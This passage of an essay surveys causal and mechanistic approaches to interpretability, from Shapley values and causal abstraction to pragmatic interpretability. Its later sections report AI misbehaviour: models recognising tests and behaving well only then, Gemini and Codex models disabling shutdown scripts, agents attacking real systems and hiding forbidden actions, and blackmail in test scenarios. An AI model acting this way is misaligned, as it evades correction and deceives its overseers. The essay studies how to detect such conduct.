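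Their simplest example is an algorithm that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 half the time. They calculate x₂'s contribution when both inputs are 1 using Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. If the researcher treats x₂ = 1 as an observation, it implies that x₁ = 1 too, and x₂ gets a credit of 1/4 even though it doesn't affect the output. If the researcher instead sets x₂ to 1 and leaves x₁ to vary as usual, x₂ correctly gets zero.

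This conflicts with Karimi's criticism that LIME, which explains an output from the network's behaviour on similar inputs, changes inputs independently and so creates combinations that the real world would never produce. That is a serious fault when the aim is advice. But the formula's response to a $100,000 salary combined with the savings of someone who earns $75,000 is still a fact about the lender's formula, and changing the inputs independently is the way to find it.

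Karimi expects the objection that the theorems are empty, and replies that they define an ideal, like the Bayes optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors that the true probabilities allow. Nobody has such a classifier for a realistic task, but it gives researchers a target, and Karimi wants the true causal model to play the same role for explanations. This is a reasonable defence of the sufficiency theorem, but it doesn't help with necessity, because one can match the Bayes optimal classifier without knowing the true probabilities. For example, if both kinds of error are equally bad, a spam filter should make the same decision whether an email has a 60% or a 90% chance of being spam.

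Elsewhere, Karimi makes the more moderate claim that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what the user wants to do. Correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or biases. Karimi also calls structural causal models "one principled framework" for causal questions, rather than the only one. The loan and rice examples support the more moderate claim well, because they show that advice depends on causal assumptions about the world but that a useful answer can come from a small part of the true model.

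### One model for the dinner and the network

Geiger and colleagues' restaurant model includes both the world and the network in a single chain, which runs from the dinner to the text, then to the activations, and then to the rating. Questions about the world and about the network therefore concern different variables in the same model.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that good food raises the chance of good service from 0.4 to 0.8, perhaps because good kitchens attract better waiters. Write 1 for good and 0 for bad. The review reports both facts accurately, and the network has internal features f and s that copy them:

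f = Food

s = Service

Rating = 1 + f + 2s

| Situation | f | Average s | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restaurant serves bad food | 0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| It serves bad food, but a researcher patches f to 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| It serves good food | 1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

Changing the feature raises the rating by 1 star, and changing the food raises it by 1.8. The extra 0.8 comes through service, since good food raises the chance of good service by 0.4 and good service adds two stars. Both answers are right. An owner deciding whether to hire a better chef needs the total effect of food, 1.8, while someone checking how heavily the network weighs its food feature needs the direct effect, 1, which excludes anything that passes through service.

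The joint model also shows which experiments should agree. The edits that Abraham and colleagues collected hold every other aspect of the dinner constant, so they measure a direct effect. In the invented example, such an edit would change the rating by 1, just as the patch does. If the edit changed it by 1 and the patch by only 0.3, the results would conflict, and the researcher should suspect a wrong feature or a second route through the network. A gap between 1 and 1.8 would not be a reason to suspect either.

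Edits are also useful for comparing a network with people. In the benchmark by Abraham and colleagues, changing the service from bad to good raised human ratings by an average of 0.98 stars and BERT's by 1.42. For noise, the figures were close, at 0.72 and 0.75. BERT seems to have given service more weight than people did, and we can make this comparison without knowing whether good food leads to good service.

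Interpreting the 1.8 as the effect of better food does require a causal model of the world. Suppose instead that food has no effect on service, but good managers hire both good cooks and good waiters. Existing reviews could look the same, with good service at 80% of the restaurants with good food and 40% of the others. The average ratings of the two groups would still differ by 1.8. But hiring a better cook would raise the average rating by only 1, because the waiters would be the same. Patching can't distinguish these two worlds, since the network is identical in both.

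Single cases are harder still, because the probabilities of good service with bad food (0.4) and with good food (0.8) don't determine how better food would affect a particular restaurant. If good food improves the service at 40% of restaurants and never makes it worse, then 40% of restaurants would gain three stars from better food and the other 60% would gain one. If instead whether a restaurant would have good service with good food is independent of whether it would have it with bad food, 48% would gain three stars, 44% would gain one, and 8% would lose one because their service got worse. The average gain is 1.8 stars in both cases. Karimi's demand for structural equations is therefore justified when an owner asks whether better food would have helped a particular restaurant.

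### Estimating the effects of concepts

When researchers build a joint model of a real system, the network is the only part they can have in full. They must learn which facts cause which from experiments or knowledge of the subject, and they need an account of how those facts become text. They also need evidence that the network's internal features stand for the facts, which was only an assumption in the invented example. For questions about single cases, they must also know or infer the background factors.

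One might hope to read the arrows of the world off a trained model. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when this is possible. A model trained on ice cream sales and drownings may predict more drownings when someone enters higher sales, although ice cream drowns nobody. Cheng and colleagues change one input at a time, hold the rest constant and average the change in the prediction. They proved that this average is nonzero for exactly the direct causes of the real outcome, provided that:

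- the data include every relevant variable;
- no input is an effect of the outcome;
- the model has learned the probabilities exactly;
- the patterns of dependence in the data match the causal graph.

In the ice cream case, hot weather could be the missing variable. The method can still work, with some false positives, when direct causes are missing but the data contain their causes or effects as stand-ins. The method fails if a missing cause has no stand-in. Even under ideal conditions, it finds only direct causes, so it would give zero to a cause that works entirely through other inputs.

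Recent work on language models mostly avoids needing a causal graph by estimating direct effects. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' stated reasons match what influences their answers. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, to edit one concept in a question and leave the rest unchanged. They collected 50 responses to each version, estimated how far the edit shifted the distribution of answers, and compared this shift with how often the model's explanations cited the concept.

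In a preliminary example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, and still preferred the woman 70% of the time after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender. In the main experiment, on 30 questions about social bias, the correlation between actual and stated influence was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, the correlations were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few questions, and the ranges for the three models overlap heavily.

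Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, and they report that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Holding everything else constant is the right way to test whether a model responds to gender itself. But it doesn't show whether a candidate would have got the job had she been a man, because her gender may have affected her education and career.

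Toker and colleagues estimate effects of this wider kind by inventing the causal model behind their data. Each of their three datasets has at least eight concepts, linked by equations. When they change one concept, the equations update the concepts it affects, and GPT-4o then writes the new text. In their CV data, gender affects the applicant's quality label only through other concepts, such as education and work experience, so its direct effect on the label is zero but its total effect is not. If a network had learned these rules perfectly, editing only the gender in a CV would not change its prediction, even though gender still affected applicants' quality labels.

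Toker and colleagues used the datasets to test eight explanation methods on five models. The best method looked up existing texts that had the desired concept value and were otherwise similar to the original, using a network trained on the same task to judge similarity. It put the effects of two concept changes in the right order 74% of the time. Asking a language model to rewrite the text scored 49%, about the same as guessing, although rewriting had beaten this kind of matching on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that crowdworkers and language models both make small edits, so the older benchmark rewarded imitation of human editing. The benchmarks also measure different effects, since the crowdworkers' edits hold other concepts constant and the invented equations let them change.

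Surprisingly, telling the rewriting model about the causal structure didn't clearly help. Toker and colleagues write that the model did best when the prompt listed which concepts to hold constant and which could change as a result, but their scores contradict this. When the prompt said to hold every other concept constant, the average error was lower (0.54 against 0.57) and the order was right more often (58% against 54%). A list of which concepts may change doesn't provide the equations that determine how much they change.

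Toker and colleagues argue that their invented equations don't have to match reality, because a faithful explanation describes the model rather than the world. That is fair when the aim is to compare explanation methods, but the effects depend on the equations. In the restaurant example, service is worth two stars and food 1.8. If good food raised the chance of good service by more than 0.5, food would have the larger total effect, even though the network hadn't changed. A ranking of which factors most affect a model's output in an invented hospital may therefore be wrong for the same model in a real one.

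## The view that a mechanism is more than a set of causes

Some philosophers of science think that mechanisms explain through the relation "is part of". A causal graph has no symbol for this relation, so if they are right, even a complete set of causes would leave out part of the explanation.

### Activities or counterfactuals

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) described mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". On this view, an explanation has to include what the parts do and how their arrangement lets them do it together. *What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward, 2002) gave a leaner account, in which the parts behave according to generalisations that stay true under interventions, and one part's behaviour can in principle be changed without changing that of the others. Both conditions concern what would happen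 if something were different, so they can be expressed as counterfactuals.

A neural network meets Woodward's conditions for a mechanism almost perfectly. The equation for each unit holds whatever values a researcher gives the other units, and the researcher can change one equation without changing the rest. But much the same is true of arbitrary blocks of the network, including blocks that nobody would find explanatory. Calling what a block does an "activity" doesn't help to choose between ways of dividing the network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanists have generally avoided strict definitions and tried to describe how scientists use the word "mechanism".

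Joshi and colleagues cite both papers for the claim that mechanistic explanation originally meant describing how causes produce effects. They conclude that interpretability researchers inherited causal commitments along with the term "mechanistic". This is fair, since both accounts require causes, but it doesn't explain how to tell which causes are parts of the mechanism.

### Craver's test and the objection to it

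Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* discusses constitutive explanation, which accounts for what a whole does by the activities and organisation of its parts rather than by earlier events. When a Mimosa plant folds its leaves, the earlier cause is someone's touch. The constitutive explanation is that certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016, *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*).

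Craver's mutual manipulability test counts something as a component of the mechanism if:

1. it is a part of the whole;
2. some intervention on the part changes what the whole does;
3. some intervention on the whole changes what the part does.

Blocking the potassium channels affects the folding, and touching the plant affects the potassium, so the potassium release passes.

Baumgartner and Gebharter object that the third condition requires an impossible experiment. Craver took his notion of an intervention from Woodward, and an ideal intervention on one variable may affect a second only through the first. To test whether the folding affects the potassium, a researcher would have to change the folding and let that change alter the cells. But the folding consists of what the cells do, so any change to the folding is already a change somewhere in the cells. If ideal interventions are required,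 no part passes the test, so mechanisms have no components. Counting the simultaneous change as an effect would mean that wholes cause their own parts, which most mechanists reject.

One could relax the definition and allow an intervention to change both levels at once. The test is then coherent, but Baumgartner and Gebharter show that it no longer provides evidence of constitution, because an intervention that changed two separate things would give the same results as one that changed a whole and its part. They propose looking for "fat-handedness", meaning that every intervention on the whole also changes at least one of its supposed parts. If nobody can find a way to change the whole without changing any of these parts, the best explanation is that they constitute it.

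Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) answered the critics in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* with a revised test based on matched experiments at the two levels. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) criticised the revision in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*.

### A circuit and the behaviour it makes up

How strongly the objection applies to neural networks depends on what "the behaviour" means. If it means the number of stars, there is no problem, because layer six runs before the output and a patch there causes the stars to change in the ordinary sense. But a researcher who says that a circuit makes up the network's way of judging food means the whole process from text to stars. The circuit is part of that process, so changing the circuit changes the process at the same moment.

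In practice, researchers intervene on the input, the review, rather than on the whole process, and observe the circuit. Craver's test then becomes two ordinary causal experiments, one testing whether the input affects the component and the other whether the component affects the output. This avoids the objection, but a component can pass both tests and still have nothing to do with judging food.

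Suppose that an attention head outputs two numbers, h = (f, s), for food and service. Later layers read only the second number, and they get the food from a separate unit, g = f:

Rating = 3 + g + h₂

A review with good food and rude service (f = 1, s = −1) gets 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 stars.

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the food in the review to bad (f = −1) | The head's output changes from (1, −1) to (−1, −1) |
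| Set the head's output to zero | The rating rises from 3 to 4 |
| Copy the head's output from the bad-food run into the good-food run | The rating stays at 3 |

The top two rows satisfy Craver's conditions, yet the head contributes nothing to how the network judges food. The interchange intervention in the last row shows this because it tests whether the change that the food made to the head also affects the rating.

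An alignment map answers the original objection more directly. In the network that finds the larger of two numbers, the map defines the variable D as Y₁ + Y₂. Setting those units therefore sets D by definition, with no causal arrow between them. Researchers don't have to change the whole while holding its parts fixed, or infer from failed experiments that the two are inseparable.

But the map doesn't determine which parts belong to the mechanism. If we add a fourth hidden unit, Y₄, that feeds into no later unit, and assign it to D along with Y₁ and Y₂, the map can ignore its value. The sum-and-difference algorithm will still agree with the network on every interchange intervention. Craver wanted explanations to describe "all and only" the relevant components, and Y₄ isn't one, because it never affects the output. To give a constitutive explanation, causal abstraction therefore needs another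 rule, such as excluding every unit that the agreement doesn't depend on.

### How philosophers apply this to AI

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook use the mechanist tradition to criticise explaining AI systems one question at a time. They accept that LIME and counterfactual explanations answer particular questions well, but argue that no number of such answers adds up to an understanding of how the whole system works, which people need to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

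One example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the label as important doesn't explain why the model relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which explains the mistake and makes similar ones predictable.

Kästner and Crook recommend three strategies from the life sciences. Decomposition splits a behaviour into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned. They illustrate all three with work by Chris Olah's team on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The team found neurons that respond to curves and traced their connections back through five layers and about 50,000 parameters to the input. They tested the neurons on artificial shapes to rule out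 the possibility that they recognised only a few particular curved objects. One researcher then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the algorithm the team had inferred, and the new network's responses were very similar to the original's.

Patching can show that a part matters, while successful recomposition shows that the researchers' description is complete enough to rebuild the part from. This evidence isn't conclusive, because two different algorithms can give the same responses, though here the new network copied the structure of the old one. Explaining a curve detector in the early layers also doesn't explain InceptionV1 "as a whole".

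In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza applies the definition from 2000 to an image classifier. The entities are its neurons, filters and circuits, the activities are the operations they perform, and the process starts with an input image and ends with a probability for each class. Rabiza admits that it is unclear in what sense the parts of a network are entities, and assumes that neurons are abstractions of hardware components. That assumption is doubtful, because the same network can run on different chips, and one piece of a chip can compute many units in turn. Craver's requirement that components be physical parts of the whole makes more sense here if it means parts of the computation.

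Philosophers also disagree about whether a network has one correct set of parts. Williams and colleagues argue that it does not, because the best decomposition depends on whether the researcher wants to control the outputs, understand how the network generalises or detect deception, and because science often needs several models of the same thing. They note that causal abstraction fits this pluralism, since it allows descriptions at different levels to serve different purposes.

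Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to disagree in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each of their four requirements for a mechanistic explanation excludes something:

- **Model-level** excludes explanations of the larger system around the network, such as its tools or the reasoning it writes out.
- **Ontic** excludes useful fictions that don't refer to anything real in the network.
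- **Causal-mechanistic** excludes explanations by correlation, by purpose or by general law.
- **Falsifiable** excludes explanations that no experiment could refute.

But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person asking, and that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. Their position is compatible with Williams and colleagues' position if several descriptions can all refer to real parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that model-level explanations may not be enough for systems that run a model many times or combine several models.

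Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer. Taken literally, this definition would reject even the correct explanation of the small network. For the inputs 3 and 5, the sum-and-difference algorithm computes S = 8 and D = 2, whereas the hidden units hold 0, 2 and 8. The two sets match only once we specify that D corresponds to Y₁ + Y₂. Explanatory faithfulness therefore requires an alignment map. It also requires interventions, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the causal structure to match too.

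### Preferring the shorter description

Researchers still have to get their candidate parts from somewhere. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from the principle that the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. They separate a network's syntax, a diagram of boxes and wires, from its semantics, the function that each box computes. If · takes each box to its function, then

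I_S = I_C ∘ ·

where I_S gives an explanation for each box in the diagram and I_C gives one for each function. The equation requires the two routes to agree. Nobody may label a box "judges the food" because of where it sits in the diagram if its function doesn't support the label.

An explanation must also contain enough detail to reconstruct each box's function to within a chosen margin of error. The description "a mathematical function" is true of every box but lacks that detail. The compare-and-pick algorithm would also be insufficient because it discards the distance between the two numbers.

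Among the explanations that pass, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description, measured in bits:

total length = diagram + functions of the boxes + interpretation of those functions

They calculate the first two terms for a small classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features. Each parameter counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire counts as 16.

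| Decomposition | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 3 × 16 = 48 | 256 × 8 = 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Several smaller boxes | 10 × 16 = 160 | 208 × 8 = 1,664 | 1,824 |

The number of bits assigned to each box or wire determines which total is smaller, although the paper says the exact numbers matter less than the comparison. At 60 bits each, the large box would need 2,228 bits and the smaller ones 2,264.

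The third term, the effort of interpretation, is harder still because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues prove that, under one condition, compressing the first two terms can't make the total longer. The code must never give a shorter description to a network that people find harder to interpret, and finding such a code is most of the problem.

The proposal addresses the requirement about parts and wholes. It also gives a reason to choose between rival decompositions, while causal abstraction only tests the ones a researcher supplies. The proposal shows that this choice involves a tradeoff. Researchers who require every new component to match an original one will miss any function that is spread over several original components. They can find such functions if they require only the network's overall output to match, but the new components may then not correspond to anything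 in the original network.

Gauderis and colleagues present their method as a way to find candidates for causal abstraction, not to replace it. The method can't replace causal abstraction because the shortest description can be wrong, as when the sparse autoencoder merged food and service into one feature. Only interventions that change one without the other would reveal that mistake. The framework lets researchers include such interventions when they measure the error, but doesn't require them to.

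### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Gauderis and colleagues account for the reader with a term that they can't yet measure. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) instead include the reader in the definition of interpretability. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves something unchanged. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a later paper on the same approach, gives the example of f(z) = |z|, whose output doesn't change when z becomes −z. Barbiero and colleagues call a model interpretable to a particular person if it satisfies four symmetry conditions, which the table applies to the restaurant reviews.

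| Condition | What it would mean for the reviews |
|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The person can put a review into their own terms, predict the stars, and get the network's answer |
| Information invariance | A short summary, such as the quality of each aspect of the dinner, contains everything in the text that affects the rating |
| Concept-closure invariance | The network's "good food" variable applies to exactly the reviews that the person would say praise the food |
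| Structural invariance | The network combines the aspects in a way the person can reason about, such as a weighted sum |

The last condition means a model can be interpretable to one person but not to another. Their example is a model that favours the answer 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A researcher who can reason about both weighted sums and functions with a bend in them can simulate it, but a student who can reason only about weighted sums can't.

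Information invariance is there because nobody could check every possible input. Even a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. (The paper says this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is closer to 10⁸⁰, but 10³⁰ is impractical enough.)

The proposal contributes most to the correspondence requirement. An alignment map leaves open whether "good food" is the right name for a variable. Concept closure makes the name testable. For example, a feature labelled "coffee" would fail if it also responded to coffins. The proposal is weaker on mechanisms. Inference equivariance resembles the agreement test in causal abstraction, but it compares outputs on ordinary inputs without intervening inside the network. Someone who believed that the small network used compare-and-pick would predict every output correctly. Barbiero and colleagues accept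 that prediction isn't enough, but the properties they add, such as linearity, concern the form of the function, not whether the network carries out the proposed steps.

They also express interventions and counterfactuals as forms of Bayesian inversion, which means updating a probability distribution on evidence. Observing that X = x still differs from setting X to x, because to represent do(X = x) they first discard X's dependence on its causes and then treat x as the evidence. This common notation might let one algorithm handle both kinds of question, but the researcher still has to supply the causal assumptions.

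Joshi and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that the proposal doesn't explain how violating a symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an existing method. Barbiero and colleagues give some indications, such as concepts that don't match human meanings, but they don't trace a specific failure to a specific violation. The second, more serious objection is that researchers who look only for structure that respects human concepts may overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour but has no familiar name, which could be the structure that matters most to a safety researcher.

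Joshi and colleagues nevertheless consider symmetries a useful complement to identifiability. Identifiability specifies which descriptions the evidence can't distinguish, while symmetries add the changes of description under which an explanation should still hold. Gauderis and colleagues add that the four conditions suit the design of new models better than the study of existing ones, which weren't built to satisfy them. The conditions can therefore supplement causal abstraction by checking whether the names it uses match human usage, but they can't replace its tests of what happens inside the network.

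### Comparing algorithms without naming them

All the proposals so far require someone to write down an explanation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva avoid this by asking only whether two networks use the same algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list every such network, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer from a sample. They create variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change the algorithm. They then check whether the network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. They measure resemblance by how closely a linear transformation can match one set of activations to the other. The score is 0 if the network always resembles its own variant more, and 1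 if it does so only half the time, in which case the two networks are indistinguishable by this measure.

They tested the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote four programs that sort the list and two that count, then made 100 networks from each program. Networks built from the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how closely related two algorithms were.

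The next test used language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found one circuit for this task in two GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia family. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This is weaker evidence than the first test provided, because the Pythia models also share an architecture and training data, and the method may have detected those similarities rather than a shared algorithm.

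Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all words and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mainly on grammar. It was no different from the average for articles and prepositions. Results like these might help researchers break a task that nobody can describe as a single algorithm into simpler tasks.

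The method is most useful for the requirement about scope. If two versions of a model score as equivalent, researchers have some reason to think an explanation of the old version holds for the new one. They could also study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

The method extends causal abstraction, from which it takes its definitions of a circuit, an interpretation and an implementation. As in causal abstraction, the result depends on the level of detail. Almost no other network implements an interpretation that describes every part of a network, but every network with the same behaviour implements one that describes only how inputs lead to outputs. Researchers don't have to name the algorithm, but they still have to find the circuit to know which components they can safely alter.

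## The view that no shared framework is needed

Pragmatic interpretability judges an explanation by what people can do with it, whereas the proposals so far judge it by how well it matches the network or the world. On this view, a rough idea of what goes on inside a model is good enough if it lets engineers stop the model from misbehaving, even if nobody can state the idea's estimand or list the rival ideas that would have worked too.

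The fullest statement of this approach is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and urged more researchers to work on practical problems. Nanda helped found the field. A few months before the post, Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers take the pragmatic approach.

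Nanda and colleagues don't argue against causal theory, and they would welcome any method, however complicated, that demonstrably works on an important task. By their standard, a shared framework is justified only if it helps people get results that they couldn't get as easily without it.

### Choosing a task that matters

The Google DeepMind team's long-term goal is for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to go well. From this they derive a "North Star", a nearer goal that would help, and then a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a probe, and develop new methods only when those fail.

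The main example given for this view comes from Anthropic. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour (actions that go against what its developers intended), the rate was 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was in a test and on one saying it was talking to a real user. Subtracting this vector during the tests raised the rate to about 8%. Nobody had identified the circuit the model uses to recognise tests, and sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better than the single vector.

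In another example, the team explained a model's behaviour without examining its internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut it down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. The team could therefore explain the resistance by saying that clearer instructions would have prevented it. Wachter and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation for loan decisions. It may not apply to other models, though, because Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

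### The disappointment with internal metrics

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed the activations at a given level of sparsity, and the scores improved. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a slightly smaller error would allow them to do. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda admitted to having learned little in the first half of that year.

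The researchers learned more when they applied the autoencoders to practical tasks. They had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. One partial exception was detecting personal information in text, but even there the ordinary probe did better when all the data were in English. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model.

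Sparse autoencoders turned out to be good at finding things nobody was looking for. For example, researchers studying why models make up facts came across features that seemed to track whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know something simple. Nanda concluded that sparse autoencoders are useful for generating hypotheses, but work less well than probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

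The reconstruction score could not have shown this difference, because an autoencoder has the same score whichever job it does. This is a good reason to distrust reconstruction error but a much weaker one to distrust a causal framework. Joshi and colleagues also reject low reconstruction error as evidence that an autoencoder has found real concepts, and interchange intervention accuracy measures something different. One of the Google DeepMind team's complaints also applies to causal experiments. When a component is removed, others may compensate, so the measured effect can understate what that component normally does.

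### Anthropic's investigations

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but over the previous year it had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does basic science, including new work that describes what models are thinking at several levels of abstraction.

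Lindsey gives two main reasons for the urgency. First, written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so companies need to find out why and explain it publicly.

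According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or on "what contextual factors drove its decisions". The second is a causal question, since answering it means finding out what in the context would have changed the decision. Suppose that an agent attacks a real server during a security exercise. Investigators could add a sentence to the instructions saying that the server is off limits, rerun the exercise several times, and see how often the attack still happens. They could also look for a feature that represents whether the agent took the server to be part of the exercise, and patch it. If both changes prevent the attack, and the new sentence also changes the feature, the investigators can begin to form a single explanation, in which vague instructions led the agent to mistake the server for part of the exercise, and that mistake led to the attack.

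The investigators built this explanation from a causal half and a mechanistic half without an agreed theory of how the two relate. This is probably the best argument that no shared framework is needed. But the investigators still have to show that the feature represents "part of the exercise" rather than, say, permission in general. Even if they never call it that, they need an alignment map for one variable.

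### Usefulness and understanding

Some critics think the pragmatic approach has the wrong goal. In the discussion under the Google DeepMind post, one researcher objected that demanding a route to impact within ten years steers people away from deep discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of a theory they hadn't yet invented. Others replied that most progress comes in small steps. Nanda and colleagues accept that curiosity should drive some of the field's research, and report that their team disagrees about how much. They claim there is already too much of this work, because researchers enjoy it. They also mention that Jack Lindsey, whose team produced the Sonnet result, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research.

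*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more sharply that interpretability research takes more resources than methods that use only inputs and outputs, but has to beat them on the same tasks. As a result, the work that survives is whatever improves the metric, whether or not it produces understanding. The post considers the natural language autoencoder an example that does neither.

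Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced this method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the critic is right that the descriptions could include thoughts the network never had.

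The method has nevertheless been useful. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because the method may invent descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sensibly checked these findings with independent methods. But the need for those checks means that success at rebuilding activations wasn't enough evidence by itself, which raises the question of whether success on any other task would be.

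### What success on a proxy task can show

Joshi and colleagues put this question to the pragmatists. In their view, passing a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the task but fail at the real goal. In the case of the restaurant reviews, suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect whether the diner liked the food, using reviews in which the food and service are always both good or both bad. In real use, food and service differ in 30% of reviews, and the food is better in half of those.

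| What the probe detects | Accuracy on held-out reviews from the same source | Accuracy when food and service differ | Accuracy in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Good service | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Anything good | 100% | 50% | 85% |

Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that such failures happen in practice. In that study, probes based on sparse autoencoders failed when the data changed. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to an identification problem, in that the training data did not determine which features should carry over to new data. They also list edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and steering vectors that behave differently on unfamiliar text.

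A pragmatist can answer that the third column of the table is a test. A handful of reviews with bad food and good service would expose both wrong probes, and the researcher could write them without a theorem. The Google DeepMind post already recommends tests of this kind. It warns that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", then miss real deception, and it advises researchers to keep asking what would happen on different data. The team also learned about the weakness of autoencoder probes by testing its own prediction. The two sides therefore hardly disagree on the need to rule out rivals.

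The Sonnet experiment shows how demanding such tests must be. The chosen steering vector stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test and made it more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario. Several other vectors had the first effect but not the second, which was the one that mattered. The rise from 0% to 8% also has a rival explanation. The vector might have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt this but consider it important to check. One could do so by subtracting the same vector in conversations that the model already treats as real. If the vector affects only whether the model treats a conversation as a test, the model's behaviour should barely change.

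Researchers can sometimes rule out a rival explanation by redesigning the task. In an earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams who didn't know the goal to find it. The Google DeepMind researchers admire this experiment but point out that the teams' training data included obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used an automated benchmark that also requires investigating a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents equipped with their method could succeed even without the model's training data, so searching that data can't explain their success.

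### Predicting failures or finding them

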